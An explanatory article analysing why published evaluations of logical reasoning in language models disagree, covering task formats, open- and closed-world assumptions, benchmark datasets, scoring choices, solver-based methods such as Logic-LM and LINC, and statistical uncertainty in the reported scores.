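# Why published evaluations of logical reasoning in language models disagree

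## What does a test of logical reasoning ask a language model to do?

Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions from stated premises, or judging conclusions someone else has drawn. Researchers use benchmarks to test it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule. Published scores disagree widely. Some papers report results close to guessing and others report results close to perfect, sometimes for the same model on the same dataset. *Towards LogiGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023) traced conflicts among earlier studies to differences in the benchmarks and in the task format, meaning the form of the question and of the permitted answer.

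### Premises, conclusions and kinds of inference

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion. Philosophers call it valid if the premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound argument as a valid one whose premises are actually true. For example, the premises "all toasters are made of gold" and "everything made of gold is a time-travel device" entail the conclusion "all toasters are time-travel devices". This argument is valid but not sound, because its premises are false.

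Deductive tests concern validity, so a model has to accept the premises, even where they contradict what it learned in training, and work out what follows from them.

Entailment is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". Anyone who knows the word "cousin" accepts this step, but many logicians do not call it deductively valid, because it depends on what "cousin" means and not on the form of the sentences. Test writers have to decide how much of this knowledge of word meanings a model may use.

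In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if every early riser drinks tea and Ada is an early riser, then Ada drinks tea. In induction and abduction, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes induction as based purely on statistics. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, we infer that she speaks both. Abduction instead infers the best explanation. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row and someone then sees them jogging together, the best explanation is that they have made up. A further premise can undo that inference, such as that the two still have business to settle, whereas no further premise can undo a deduction.

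Researchers who study language models use "induction" more loosely. Luo and colleagues apply the label to a question in which Timothy's son James has a brother, John, and the model must name the relation between John and Timothy. They call it inductive because a model has to learn the kinship rule from many observations. But applying the rule is deduction, so a score for "inductive reasoning" on such questions partly measures deduction.

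### One problem in four formats

Here is an invented problem with two facts and two rules:

> Ada is a gardener. Ben is a baker. Every gardener is an early riser. Every early riser drinks tea.

These premises entail that Ada drinks tea. The shortest proof has two steps, from gardener to early riser and from early riser to tea drinker, so the problem has a proof depth of 2. Luo and colleagues found that most logical reasoning datasets use one of four task formats, and this problem fits all four.

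| Task format | What follows the premises in the prompt | Correct answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which statement must be true? (A) Ben drinks tea. (B) Ben is an early riser. (C) Ada drinks tea. (D) Ada is a baker. | C | 25% |
| True/false | True or false: Ada drinks tea. | True | 50% |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Hypothesis: Ada drinks tea. Choose entailment, contradiction or neutral. | Entailment | 33.3% |
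| Free-form answer | Who must drink tea? | Ada | No fixed value |

The chance level is the average score from random guessing. With one correct answer among *k* permitted ones, it is 1/*k*. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on true/false questions, but twice the chance level on four-option questions. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes NLI datasets with two labels rather than three, entailment and non-entailment, which raises the chance level to 50%. For free-form answers, the chance level depends on the method of guessing. A program that typed random words would score almost nothing, but one that copied a random name from this text would be right half the time, because the text contains only two names.

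A program can also guess by always giving the same answer, and its score is then the share of items with that answer. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) guards against this by including equal numbers of true and false answers.

The formats also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Under the usual definition of NLI, as Clark and colleagues point out, a conclusion counts if it is something "a person would typically infer" with the help of unstated background knowledge. An annotator might well therefore accept that Ada gets up before nine o'clock, which the four premises do not strictly entail. In the multiple-choice version, changing "must" to "could" would make all four options correct, since each is consistent with the premises.

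### Unknown or false

The premises neither prove nor disprove the statement "Ben drinks tea", because Ben is a baker and no rule connects bakers with early rising or with tea. The correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption but "false" under the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that can't be proved from the premises as false.

Both conventions have their uses. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) gives the example of a flight table. If the table lists no flight from the USA to Belgium, a reader can assume that there is none. The same paper notes that mathematicians typically work in an open world. They do not treat a conjecture as false just because no one has proved it.

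The assumption affects every format. A true/false test with only two labels has no "unknown" answer, so it must either follow the closed-world assumption or leave out statements such as the one about Ben. In the NLI version, the correct label is "neutral" in an open world and "contradiction" in a closed one. In the multiple-choice version, an extra option "Ben does not drink tea" would be wrong in an open world but a second correct answer in a closed one. The closed-world assumption also goes beyond deduction as philosophers define it, because new premises can overturn its conclusions. If the premise that Ben is a gardener is added, the answer changes from "false" to "true", whereas a deductive conclusion never has to be withdrawn when premises are added.

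Scores under the closed-world and open-world assumptions are hard to compare. *FaiRR* (2022), which presents a system for deductive reasoning over text, omits a comparison with the earlier systems PRover and multiPRover, partly because they were trained on closed-world data with two labels, while FaiRR used open-world data with three.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) isolated the effect of the assumption by generating 320 scenarios, each in three versions with the same facts, rules and question. In one scenario, Service F has passed its unit tests, and a service may deploy to production if it has passed unit tests and has deployment approval. The record contains nothing about approval. The correct answer to whether Service F may deploy is "unknown" in the open-world version and "false" in the closed-world version. The third version uses a local closed-world assumption.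 Its prompt lists the kinds of statement for which the record is complete, and missing information counts as false only for those kinds.

Every prompt in this benchmark states whether the open-world or closed-world assumption applies, but the six models tested still differed in how well they followed it. Accuracy ranged from 87.19% to 100% on the open-world versions and from 69.27% to 99.69% on the closed-world versions. If a prompt omits the assumption, a model that answers "unknown" to a closed-world item is marked wrong, even though its answer is correct under the open-world assumption.

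### Seven datasets

The same few datasets recur in the literature.

- RuleTaker, by Clark and colleagues, contains computer-generated facts and rules in simple English, with true/false questions under the closed-world assumption and proof depths from 0 to 5.
- ProofWriter, by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, extends the RuleTaker data with separate closed-world and open-world versions, the latter with the additional label "unknown".
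- PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, consists of generated true/false questions that require one rule of inference, over and over (all cats are carnivores, Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore), in settings that are true, false or fictional.
- FOLIO, by Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, has 1,430 human-written conclusions with the labels true, false and unknown, plus a translation of every sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with predicates, connectives and the quantifiers "all" and "some".
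- LogiQA, by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, has 8,678 four-option questions from China's civil service examination, in English translation.
- ReClor, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, has 6,138 four-option questions, mostly from two American admission tests, the GMAT for business schools and the LSAT for law schools.
- AR-LSAT, by Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, has 2,046 five-option LSAT questions from 1991 to 2016 about ordering, grouping or assigning people under a set of rules.

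Some of these descriptions leave out decisions that affect the scores. The original ReClor questions had five options. Yu and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each to comply with the fair-use rule in copyright law, which raised the chance level from 20% to 25%. The exam questions also cover more than entailment. In ReClor's test set, only 4.6% of the questions ask which option follows logically from the passage, while more than twice as many ask for a flaw in an argument. The FOLIO annotators dealt with the "cousin" problem by adding missing everyday knowledge to the premises, such as the fact that if one place is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is also inside the third.

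ProofWriter also includes a small abduction task, in which a model must find a single fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. For "Ben drinks tea", either "Ben is a gardener" or "Ben is an early riser" would work, and the answer key has to list both. This is narrower than abduction as philosophers use the term, because the model does not have to choose the best explanation.

### From prompt to score

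Suppose a researcher wants to test a model on "Ben drinks tea", with three permitted answers and an answer key that lists "unknown" under the open-world assumption. The researcher first writes the prompt, the text that the model receives, and chooses how to word the instruction, how to present the permitted answers and whether to mention the world assumption. Belardinelli and colleagues ask for a JSON object, a machine-readable record with named fields, with one field for "true", "false" or "unknown" and another for a rationale. Sometimes the researcher also changes the question format at this stage. For one dataset, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) converts yes/no questions into two-option multiple choice, and the letter A replaces "yes" in the key.

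The researcher then decides whether to include solved examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none and a few-shot prompt has several. For a few-shot prompt, the researcher also chooses the number of examples and their content. If every example has the answer "true" or "false", the examples don't show the model a case where "unknown" is right.

The researcher also decides how much reasoning the model may write out. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, for example that Ben is a baker, that no rule applies to bakers, and that the question is therefore open. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, often have an adjustable effort setting. If a model fills in the JSON fields in the order Belardinelli and colleagues name them, it gives its answer before its rationale, so the written rationale can't help it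 reach that answer.

The model then generates its text. The researcher sets the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Belardinelli and colleagues used temperature 0 but still averaged three runs, because the output of models hosted on company servers can vary from run to run even at that setting.

Suppose the reply is "The premises do not settle what Ben drinks." A person would read this as "unknown", but answer extraction, the step that reads a final answer out of free text, may miss it if the program only searches for the three permitted words. The researcher must then mark the reply wrong, try another extraction rule, or give the text to a second model or a human reader. Belardinelli and colleagues mark a reply as incorrect if their program cannot parse it.

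Older experiments often had no such step. The model that Clark and colleagues trained produced one number for each statement, and they counted any number above zero as "true". On LogiQA, Liu and colleagues had their pre-trained models score each of the four options and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Such a model always gives a permitted answer, so it cannot lose marks for an unreadable one.

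Researchers have to choose what to compare with the answer key, and most check only the final answer. Saparov and He translated each sentence of the chain of thought into logic and tested whether it followed from the sentences before it. Tafjord and colleagues scored answers and proofs separately, and accepted a proof only if it exactly matched one in the key. On questions of proof depth 5, the older system PRover got 99.3% of the answers and 65.1% of the proofs right.

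The last step is to average the results, which requires deciding what counts as one success. Liu and colleagues gave 500 LogiQA questions to three postgraduate students, who scored 86% on average. The score rose to 95% when a question counted as correct if at least one of the three had answered it correctly. Belardinelli and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.61% of single questions correctly and got all three versions right in 86.46% of scenarios. They also calculated the score of a program that ignores the stated assumption and treats missing information the same way every time. It would answer 70% of the single questions correctly, but it would not get all three versions right in any of the 192 scenarios where the assumption can change the answer.

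## How far apart are the published results?

The spread in published scores goes back to the first benchmarks.

### Opposite results in 2020

In 2020, two research groups trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on logic problems. Clark and colleagues used RuleTaker's computer-generated rules, and their model correctly answered 99.2% of about 20,000 new questions. Liu and colleagues used LogiQA's civil service exam questions, and their best model scored 35.31%. Guessing would have scored 25%, and postgraduate students averaged 86%.

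Each group drew a conclusion that matched its own results. Clark and colleagues described transformers, the type of neural network to which RoBERTa belongs, as "soft reasoners", although they left open whether the model was really reasoning. Liu and colleagues concluded that models like RoBERTa were weak at logical reasoning. But the experiments differed in other ways besides their questions. Clark and colleagues used the larger version of RoBERTa and had about 70,000 training examples per model, roughly ten times as many as LogiQA provides. Their RuleTaker problems also had a very small vocabulary, in which Han and colleagues counted only 101 different words.

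In both papers, the detailed results are more mixed than the overall score. A RuleTaker model trained on proofs up to depth 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5, so it could handle longer proofs than it had seen. A model trained only on depth 0, where the answer is already in the text, scored 11.2% at depth 5, far worse than guessing. It probably treated conclusions five steps away as unprovable, so it rejected true statements and accepted their negations. Wording also affected scores. When crowd workers rephrased the rules in more natural English, the best model not trained on the new wording scored 66%. On LogiQA, RoBERTa correctly answered 55% of the questions about category membership but only 17% to 23% of those in the other four types, which is below chance.

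Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset, ReClor. They split its questions into those that models could answer by exploiting biases in the data and the rest. The best models of 2020 had high accuracy on the biased questions but scored close to guessing on the others. FOLIO appeared two years later, and in the paper's 2024 revision, Han and colleagues reported that the most capable public model scored only 53.1% on the stories that annotators had written from logical templates.

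### GPT-4 across one collection of datasets

Results from different papers can differ because the researchers used different methods. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *GLoRE* by testing models on twelve existing datasets in the same set-up. GPT-4's scores still varied widely across the datasets. The table lists seven of its zero-shot results.

| Dataset | Material | GPT-4 accuracy | Chance level | Points above chance |
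|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Admission test questions | 87.20% | 25% | 62.2 |
| NaN-NLI | Negation of part of a sentence | 75.74% | 33.3% | 42.4 |
| FraCaS | Entailment from several premises | 75.35% | 33.3% | 42.0 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Civil service exam questions | 72.25% | 25% | 47.3 |
| ProofWriter | Computer-generated facts and rules | 59.66% | 50% | 9.7 |
| LogiQA22 | Civil service exam questions from 2022 | 58.49% | 25% | 33.5 |
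| HELP | Effect of replacing a word with a broader or narrower one | 46.01% | 33.3% | 12.7 |

The highest and lowest scores are 41 points apart. GPT-4 scored about the same on ProofWriter and LogiQA22, but because the chance levels differ, its margin over guessing was more than three times as large on LogiQA22.

The order of difficulty has also reversed since 2020. RoBERTa was nearly perfect on generated rules and poor on exam questions, while GPT-4 did well on exam questions and only a little better than guessing on generated rules. A second group, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found the same reversal in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, where GPT-4 scored 88% on ReClor and 59% on RuleTaker, or 67% with chain-of-thought prompting. Training probably explains much of this. RoBERTa was trained on thousands of RuleTaker problems before its test, which would have taught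 it that an unprovable statement counts as false, whereas GPT-4 had only the prompt.

A later version of the GLoRE paper adds reasoning models. The best of them, Qwen's QwQ-32B, averaged 78.95% over the twelve datasets, compared with 66.34% for GPT-4. It scored 82.40% on ProofWriter, so the weakness on generated rules had largely gone. Its results were still uneven, with 93.76% on ReClor and 61.53% on HELP.

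### Reasoning models in 2025

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, introduced LogiEval, a benchmark of 6,235 questions from law school, business school, civil service and other exams. They gave seven reasoning models short prompts without extra instructions and extracted answers by exact text matching. The models' overall scores were close, ranging from 78.74% to 81.41%. Each question has two to six options, and random guessing would score about 29%.

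The scores varied much more between the ten types of question, which the paper calls task formats.

| Question type | Lowest model score | Highest model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential part | 94.88% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Definition matching | 87.35% | 96.12% | – |
| Logical sequence | 83.46% | 95.18% | – |
| Argument analysis | 81.20% | 89.90% | 85.2% |
| Odd one out | 77.93% | 88.69% | – |
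| Textual entailment | 75.20% | 83.77% | – |
| Situational judgement | 67.57% | 77.34% | – |
| Blood relations | 58.24% | 74.94% | – |
| Artificial language | 54.52% | 91.67% | – |
| Syllogism | 51.86% | 73.46% | – |

All seven models beat the human score on "essential part" questions, although LogiEval has only 55 of these. Liu and colleagues also write that models consistently outperformed people on argument analysis. Six of the seven did, but DeepSeek R1 scored 81.20%, four points below the human score. They also argue that models and people find different questions difficult. At one level of human accuracy, 18%, six of seven model answers were correct, and at another, 63%, none of the seven were. Seven answers at each level are weak evidence for a general pattern.

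Scores in the benchmark were lowest on deductive questions, where they ranged from 72.57% to 78.16%. They ranged from 77.32% to 87.67% on abductive questions, from 78.61% to 85.62% on inductive ones and from 83.10% to 90.54% on analogies. No model led in all four kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 has the highest overall score in the paper, but its lead is doubtful because weighting the four scores by the number of questions of each kind puts Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ahead, at 80.6% to DeepSeek R1's 79.4%.

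Liu and colleagues then collected the 1,617 questions that a smaller model had answered wrongly in at least two of three attempts. On this subset, LogiEval-Hard, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 80.77% to 37.97%, and on syllogisms it was 16%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to basic limits on reasoning that larger models share. But a low score is unsurprising on questions that another model had already failed, and selecting questions this way also picks up any that have a wrong answer in the key.

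Other papers from 2025 are far more negative. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier evaluations as showing that language models "cannot serve as reasoning engines". They wrote 108 yes/no questions about geometric figures, each in four versions. One question is whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. Most of the 24 models scored about 50.93%, the score for always answering "no". The best model, GPT-4, scored 72.30% in the zero-shot test.

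These findings don't contradict the LogiEval results as directly as the publication dates suggest. Raganato and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and included no reasoning models. Their standard prompt also limited replies to "yes" or "no", so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps. When they asked for a rationale before the answer, GPT-4's score rose slightly, to 74.92%. Their paper is good evidence about the chat models of 2023 and 2024, but not about the reasoning models of 2025.

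### Results from 2026

Many of the older benchmarks stop at a proof depth of 5. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) extends the range to 22. Its benchmark, ProLoNg, consists of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. For each question, the model must decide whether a statement is provable. Half of the statements are, so the chance level is 50%. Only one rule leads to each kind of conclusion, so the problems contain no dead ends. A conventional Prolog program solves even the largest in about half a second.

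They tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. They set the reasoning effort to high where a model had such a setting, and allowed 64,000 tokens of output, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. (A token is a word or part of a word.) All eight models were nearly perfect on short proofs, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate until depth 16 and scoring 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22.

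Many of the models failed by answering "unprovable" more often as the proofs grew longer. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was therefore at most 47%, slightly below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "unprovable". The same model answered 93.61% of the questions in ClosureBench correctly, although both benchmarks date from 2026 and test reasoning from rules and facts.

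Some of the correct answers were also right for the wrong reason. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made statements unprovable by altering one fact needed for the proof. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 such statements at depth 22, but named the missing fact in only 34 cases. The count of 34 is approximate because OpenAI publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, and the researchers had GPT-5.5 itself classify the summaries, with a manual check of 10%.

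Longer proofs came with longer programs, which added to the difficulty. The median program length rose from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of length and depth, the researchers asked four models questions of different depths about the same programs, with a median length of 2,604 tokens. Average accuracy on these programs was 85.5% at depth 0, where questions required no inference, compared with 99.1% on the short programs. It fell to 68.3% at depth 10 on the same programs. Length and depth had effects of similar size, so a low score at depth 22 partly reflects the difficulty of finding facts in a long text. The output limit may also have lowered scores, since the Qwen3.5 models sometimes ran out of tokens before answering.

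A model's name alone doesn't identify what a researcher tested if the model has adjustable reasoning effort. *QMFOL* (2026), another benchmark of generated logic problems, lists GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 without reasoning as separate entries.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Many of these results conflict because they come from different datasets. RoBERTa's 99% on RuleTaker and 35% on LogiQA can both be correct, because the two datasets test different things and neither score measures logical reasoning in general. The same is true of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on ClosureBench and ProLoNg.

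Different scores on the same data are harder to explain. In the GLoRE study, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on RuleTaker and measured 53.50%, barely above chance, whereas Clark and colleagues had reported 99% for the larger version. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Clark and colleagues also reached 80% with an older type of network. For GPT-4 on LogiQA 2.0, the GLoRE paper gives 72.25%, while Xu and colleagues report 81%, or 82% with chain-of-thought prompting. On ReClor, the two papers' GPT-4 scores differ by less than a point. Xu and colleagues tested some models on only 100 questions per dataset. If they did the same with GPT-4, random variation in which questions were selected could move a score of 81% by about eight points in either direction.

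The same model replies can get very different scores under different scoring rules. In an evaluation by Xu and colleagues, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 53% on ReClor for correct answers. Its score fell to 5% when they also required a correct and complete explanation.

Researchers also draw different conclusions from similar scores. GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 in GLoRE and 72.30% on the geometric questions of Raganato and colleagues. The GLoRE paper describes GPT-4 as excelling in zero-shot tests, while Raganato and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet answer even shallow reasoning problems reliably. Both conclusions are defensible because 72% is a respectable score on a competitive exam with a chance level of 25%, but a poor one on single-step questions with a chance level of about 51%.

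Other descriptions fit the numbers less well. Han and colleagues call the 53.1% on FOLIO "slightly better than random", although guessing among three labels would score about 33%. In the LogiEval paper, Liu and colleagues call scores of 51.86% and 54.85% on five-option syllogisms "near-random", although guessing would score 20%. The GLoRE paper calls GPT-4's 87.20% on ReClor near-human, but that score is above the paper's human average of 63% and below only its human ceiling of 100%.

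In one paper, the conclusion conflicts with the scores. Moreira (2025), in *Human-Level Reasoning?*, gave eight puzzles to 15 models and 80 students and professors, and concluded that a gap remains between artificial and human intelligence. The models averaged 73.4 points out of 100 and the people 69.6. The models' lead depends on one puzzle, which assigns the numbers 17, 49 and 95 to January, February and March and asks for the number for May. The intended answer is 254, formed by writing 25, the square of 5, followed by 4, the number of letters in "maio", the Portuguese word for May. Only one model and 31.2% of the people found it. Moreira credited the models with 60% on this puzzle, apparently by also accepting 229, which fits a quadratic formula through the three given numbers. If only 254 counts, the averages are about 67 for the models and 69 for the people.

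## Why do two papers score the same model differently on the same dataset?

Two papers tested GPT-4 on the FOLIO dataset and got opposite results when they compared chain-of-thought prompting with a method that leaves the reasoning to a symbolic solver, a program that derives answers from formulas by fixed logical rules. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) reported that accuracy rose from 70.58% with chain-of-thought prompting to 78.92% with the solver. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reported that it fell from 75.3% to 72.5%.

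### How the two methods work

Logic-LM and LINC both use GPT-4 to translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, then use a solver to determine the answer. For example, "Every gardener is an early riser" becomes ∀x (Gardener(x) → EarlyRiser(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a gardener, then x is an early riser". On FOLIO, both use Prover9 as the solver. The answer is "true" if the conclusion follows from the translated premises, "false" if its negation follows, and "uncertain" if neither does.

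A solver doesn't make invalid inferences, but it can use only the information in the formulas. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, the premises say that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both sentences but didn't add a formula stating that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gains knowledge and answered "uncertain". With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 made different mistakes. When asked whether platypuses are reptiles, it wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this but answered "false" instead of "uncertain".

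The two experiments on FOLIO differed in most other respects.

| | Logic-LM | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 204 | 182 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Not specified | June 2023 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2 | 8 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.8 |
| Replies per question | 1 | 10, with a majority vote |
| Form of the answer | Option A, B or C | True, false or uncertain |
| If the formulas fail to run | Chain-of-thought answer | Error, which counts as wrong |
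| Chain-of-thought score | 70.58% | 75.3% |
| Solver score | 78.92% | 72.5% |

Pan and colleagues describe their 204 questions as the whole FOLIO test set. But Olausson and colleagues point out that the test set is not public, and the validation set, which they used, also has 204 questions. So both groups almost certainly started with the same questions. Olausson and colleagues then removed 22 of them because of errors in the answer key.

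### What the differences can explain on FOLIO

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of correct answers, which limits how much the 22 removed questions can explain. Logic-LM answered 161 of the 204 questions correctly, and chain-of-thought answered 144. Even if Logic-LM got all 22 removed questions right, it would still have 139 of the remaining 182 right, or 76.4%, compared with LINC's 72.5%. LINC got five fewer questions right than chain-of-thought. The removal alone could turn Logic-LM's 17-question lead into a five-question deficit only if Logic-LM got all 22 right and chain-of-thought got all 22 wrong.

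But the removal could explain why the chain-of-thought scores differ. If chain-of-thought got only seven of the 22 right in Pan and colleagues' experiment, it scored 75.3% on the other 182, the same as in the LINC paper.

How a paper scores failed formulas matters more. In the Logic-LM experiment, GPT-4's formulas ran on 163 of 204 questions (79.9%), and the solver got 131 of those right. The formulas for the other 41 had errors such as invalid grammar, so Logic-LM used the chain-of-thought answer, which was right 30 times. That brought its score to 78.9%, higher than chain-of-thought alone. If Pan and colleagues had counted the failures as wrong answers, Logic-LM would have scored 64.2%, about six points below chain-of-thought.

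This rule has an even larger effect on AR-LSAT, the law school questions. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer, so the solver alone answered 19.6% of the questions correctly, about the chance level of 20%. Logic-LM's published score is 43.04%, and more than half of its correct answers came from chain-of-thought.

Using chain-of-thought as a fallback for questions that ended in an error would have made little difference to LINC. GPT-4 translated each question ten times, so at least one version usually ran, even though 13% of its formulas contained syntax errors. Only about 2% of the questions, three or four of the 182, ended in an error. Even if chain-of-thought had answered four such questions correctly, LINC's total would have risen from 132 to 136, one short of chain-of-thought's 137.

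The vote may have hidden another problem. A translation that leaves out a fact often still runs, but the conclusion can no longer be proved, so the solver answers "uncertain". LINC gave this answer to 57% of the questions and chain-of-thought to 41%. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) found that "uncertain" was the correct answer to only 36%. When LINC did answer "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while chain-of-thought identified 75%. LINC's majority vote may therefore have returned "uncertain" for some questions that Logic-LM passed to chain-of-thought. This would help to explain why Logic-LM scored higher, but neither group tested it.

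### Different solvers on ProofWriter

The effect of a solver also varies between datasets. In Pan and colleagues' results for GPT-4, Logic-LM scored higher than chain-of-thought on four of five datasets but lower on PrOntoQA (83.20% against 98.79%). They report an average relative improvement of 10.44% over chain-of-thought, which is an average gain of 4.9 percentage points over the five datasets.

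Logic-LM and LINC both found that a solver improved GPT-4's score on ProofWriter, but by different amounts. Logic-LM reported 79.66% with the solver and 68.11% with chain-of-thought. LINC reported 98.3% with the solver and roughly 72% with chain-of-thought. The solver scores differ by almost 19 points, although the chain-of-thought scores differ by only about 4.

The two papers used different questions. Logic-LM used 600 from the hardest part of the open-world data, where proofs have up to five steps. LINC used 360, spread evenly over proof depths from 0 to 5. Easier questions can't explain LINC's higher score, because LINC with GPT-4 was at or near 100% at every depth, including 5. Formulas that failed to run can't explain the gap either, because 99% of the formulas in the Logic-LM experiment ran. A fifth of those gave the wrong answer.

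A more likely cause is the solver. LINC used Prover9 again, but for ProofWriter, Logic-LM used Pyke, a simpler program that chains together stored facts and rules. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) tested the effect of this choice by giving the same problems to Prover9, Pyke and Microsoft's Z3, which checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. Each test used 200 questions and one solved example, rewritten in each solver's notation. There was no fallback, so a formula that failed to run counted as a wrong answer.

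The table shows their accuracy on open-world ProofWriter, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Prover9 | Z3 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.67% | 74.17% | 79.17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.00% | 82.88% | 53.33% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 62.50% | 91.00% | 36.67% |
| Command R+ | 56.66% | 87.00% | 51.50% |

With GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, the gap between Prover9 and Pyke is 16.5 points. The two scores are close to those of LINC and Logic-LM. As in Logic-LM, almost all of Pyke's formulas ran (99.83%), but many gave wrong answers. The choice of solver therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two 2023 results on ProofWriter.

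The best solver in the table depends on the model. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Command R+ did far better with Z3 than with Prover9. Each solver has its own notation, so changing the solver also changes the translation task, and models differ in which notation they write well.

On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with Prover9 and 36% with Z3, mainly because only 40% of its Z3 formulas ran. Lam and colleagues could not use Pyke there because it has no built-in way to express "either A or B, but not both". The 66.5% is close to the 64.2% that Logic-LM would have scored without its fallback, which supports the view that the fallback produced Logic-LM's lead. GPT-4o's score with Prover9 also varied with the number of solved examples, from 66.5% with one to 58% with two and 62% with four.

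Lam and colleagues also reran an experiment from another 2023 paper, in which GPT-3.5 translated ProofWriter questions for Z3. With the same method, the share of formulas that ran fell from 99% to 20%, because the model now left out a closing bracket. The company that hosts a model can change it without renaming it, so two papers that both report results for "GPT-3.5" or "GPT-4" may have tested different models.

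None of these three papers tests the differences between Logic-LM and LINC one at a time, so they don't show how much of the disagreement on FOLIO comes from the removed questions, the solved examples, the temperature, the vote, the fallback or the version of GPT-4.

### How much could be chance?

Even a perfectly repeatable experiment gives an uncertain estimate if it has few questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

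*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the chain-of-thought score in the Logic-LM paper, *p* is 0.7058 and *n* is 204. The square root is 0.032, so the interval extends about six points in each direction, from 64.3% to 76.8%. This treats the 204 questions as a random sample of the questions that FOLIO's annotators could have written. Narrowing the interval to two points in each direction would take about 2,000 questions, and FOLIO has only 1,430.

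The same formula gives a margin of about three points either way for Logic-LM's score on ProofWriter and about one point for LINC's. Random selection of questions therefore can't explain a gap of almost 19 points.

These intervals are a poor way to compare two methods on the same questions, because a question that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. McNemar's test avoids this problem by using only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. In Olausson and colleagues' experiment, LINC and chain-of-thought both missed 21 questions, LINC alone missed 29 and chain-of-thought alone missed 24. If the methods were equally accurate, each of those 53 questions would be as likely to favour one method as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even, with a small correction for the fact that the counts are whole numbers:

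(|29 − 24| − 1)² / (29 + 24) = 16/53 = 0.30.

The corresponding p-value is 0.58, as Olausson and colleagues report. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that the solver makes GPT-4 worse. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points in favour of chain-of-thought to 5 points in favour of LINC.

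Pan and colleagues report no such test, and their published totals don't show how many questions only one method got right. Logic-LM got 17 more questions right than chain-of-thought, so the test statistic is (17 − 1)² divided by that unknown number. The result is significant at the 5% level if the number is 65 or less. If the two methods differed as often as LINC and chain-of-thought did, on 29% of the questions, the number would be about 59. The gain would then be barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from about 1 to 16 points. A true gain of three points would be compatible with both papers, although one reports a gain of eight points and the other a loss of three.

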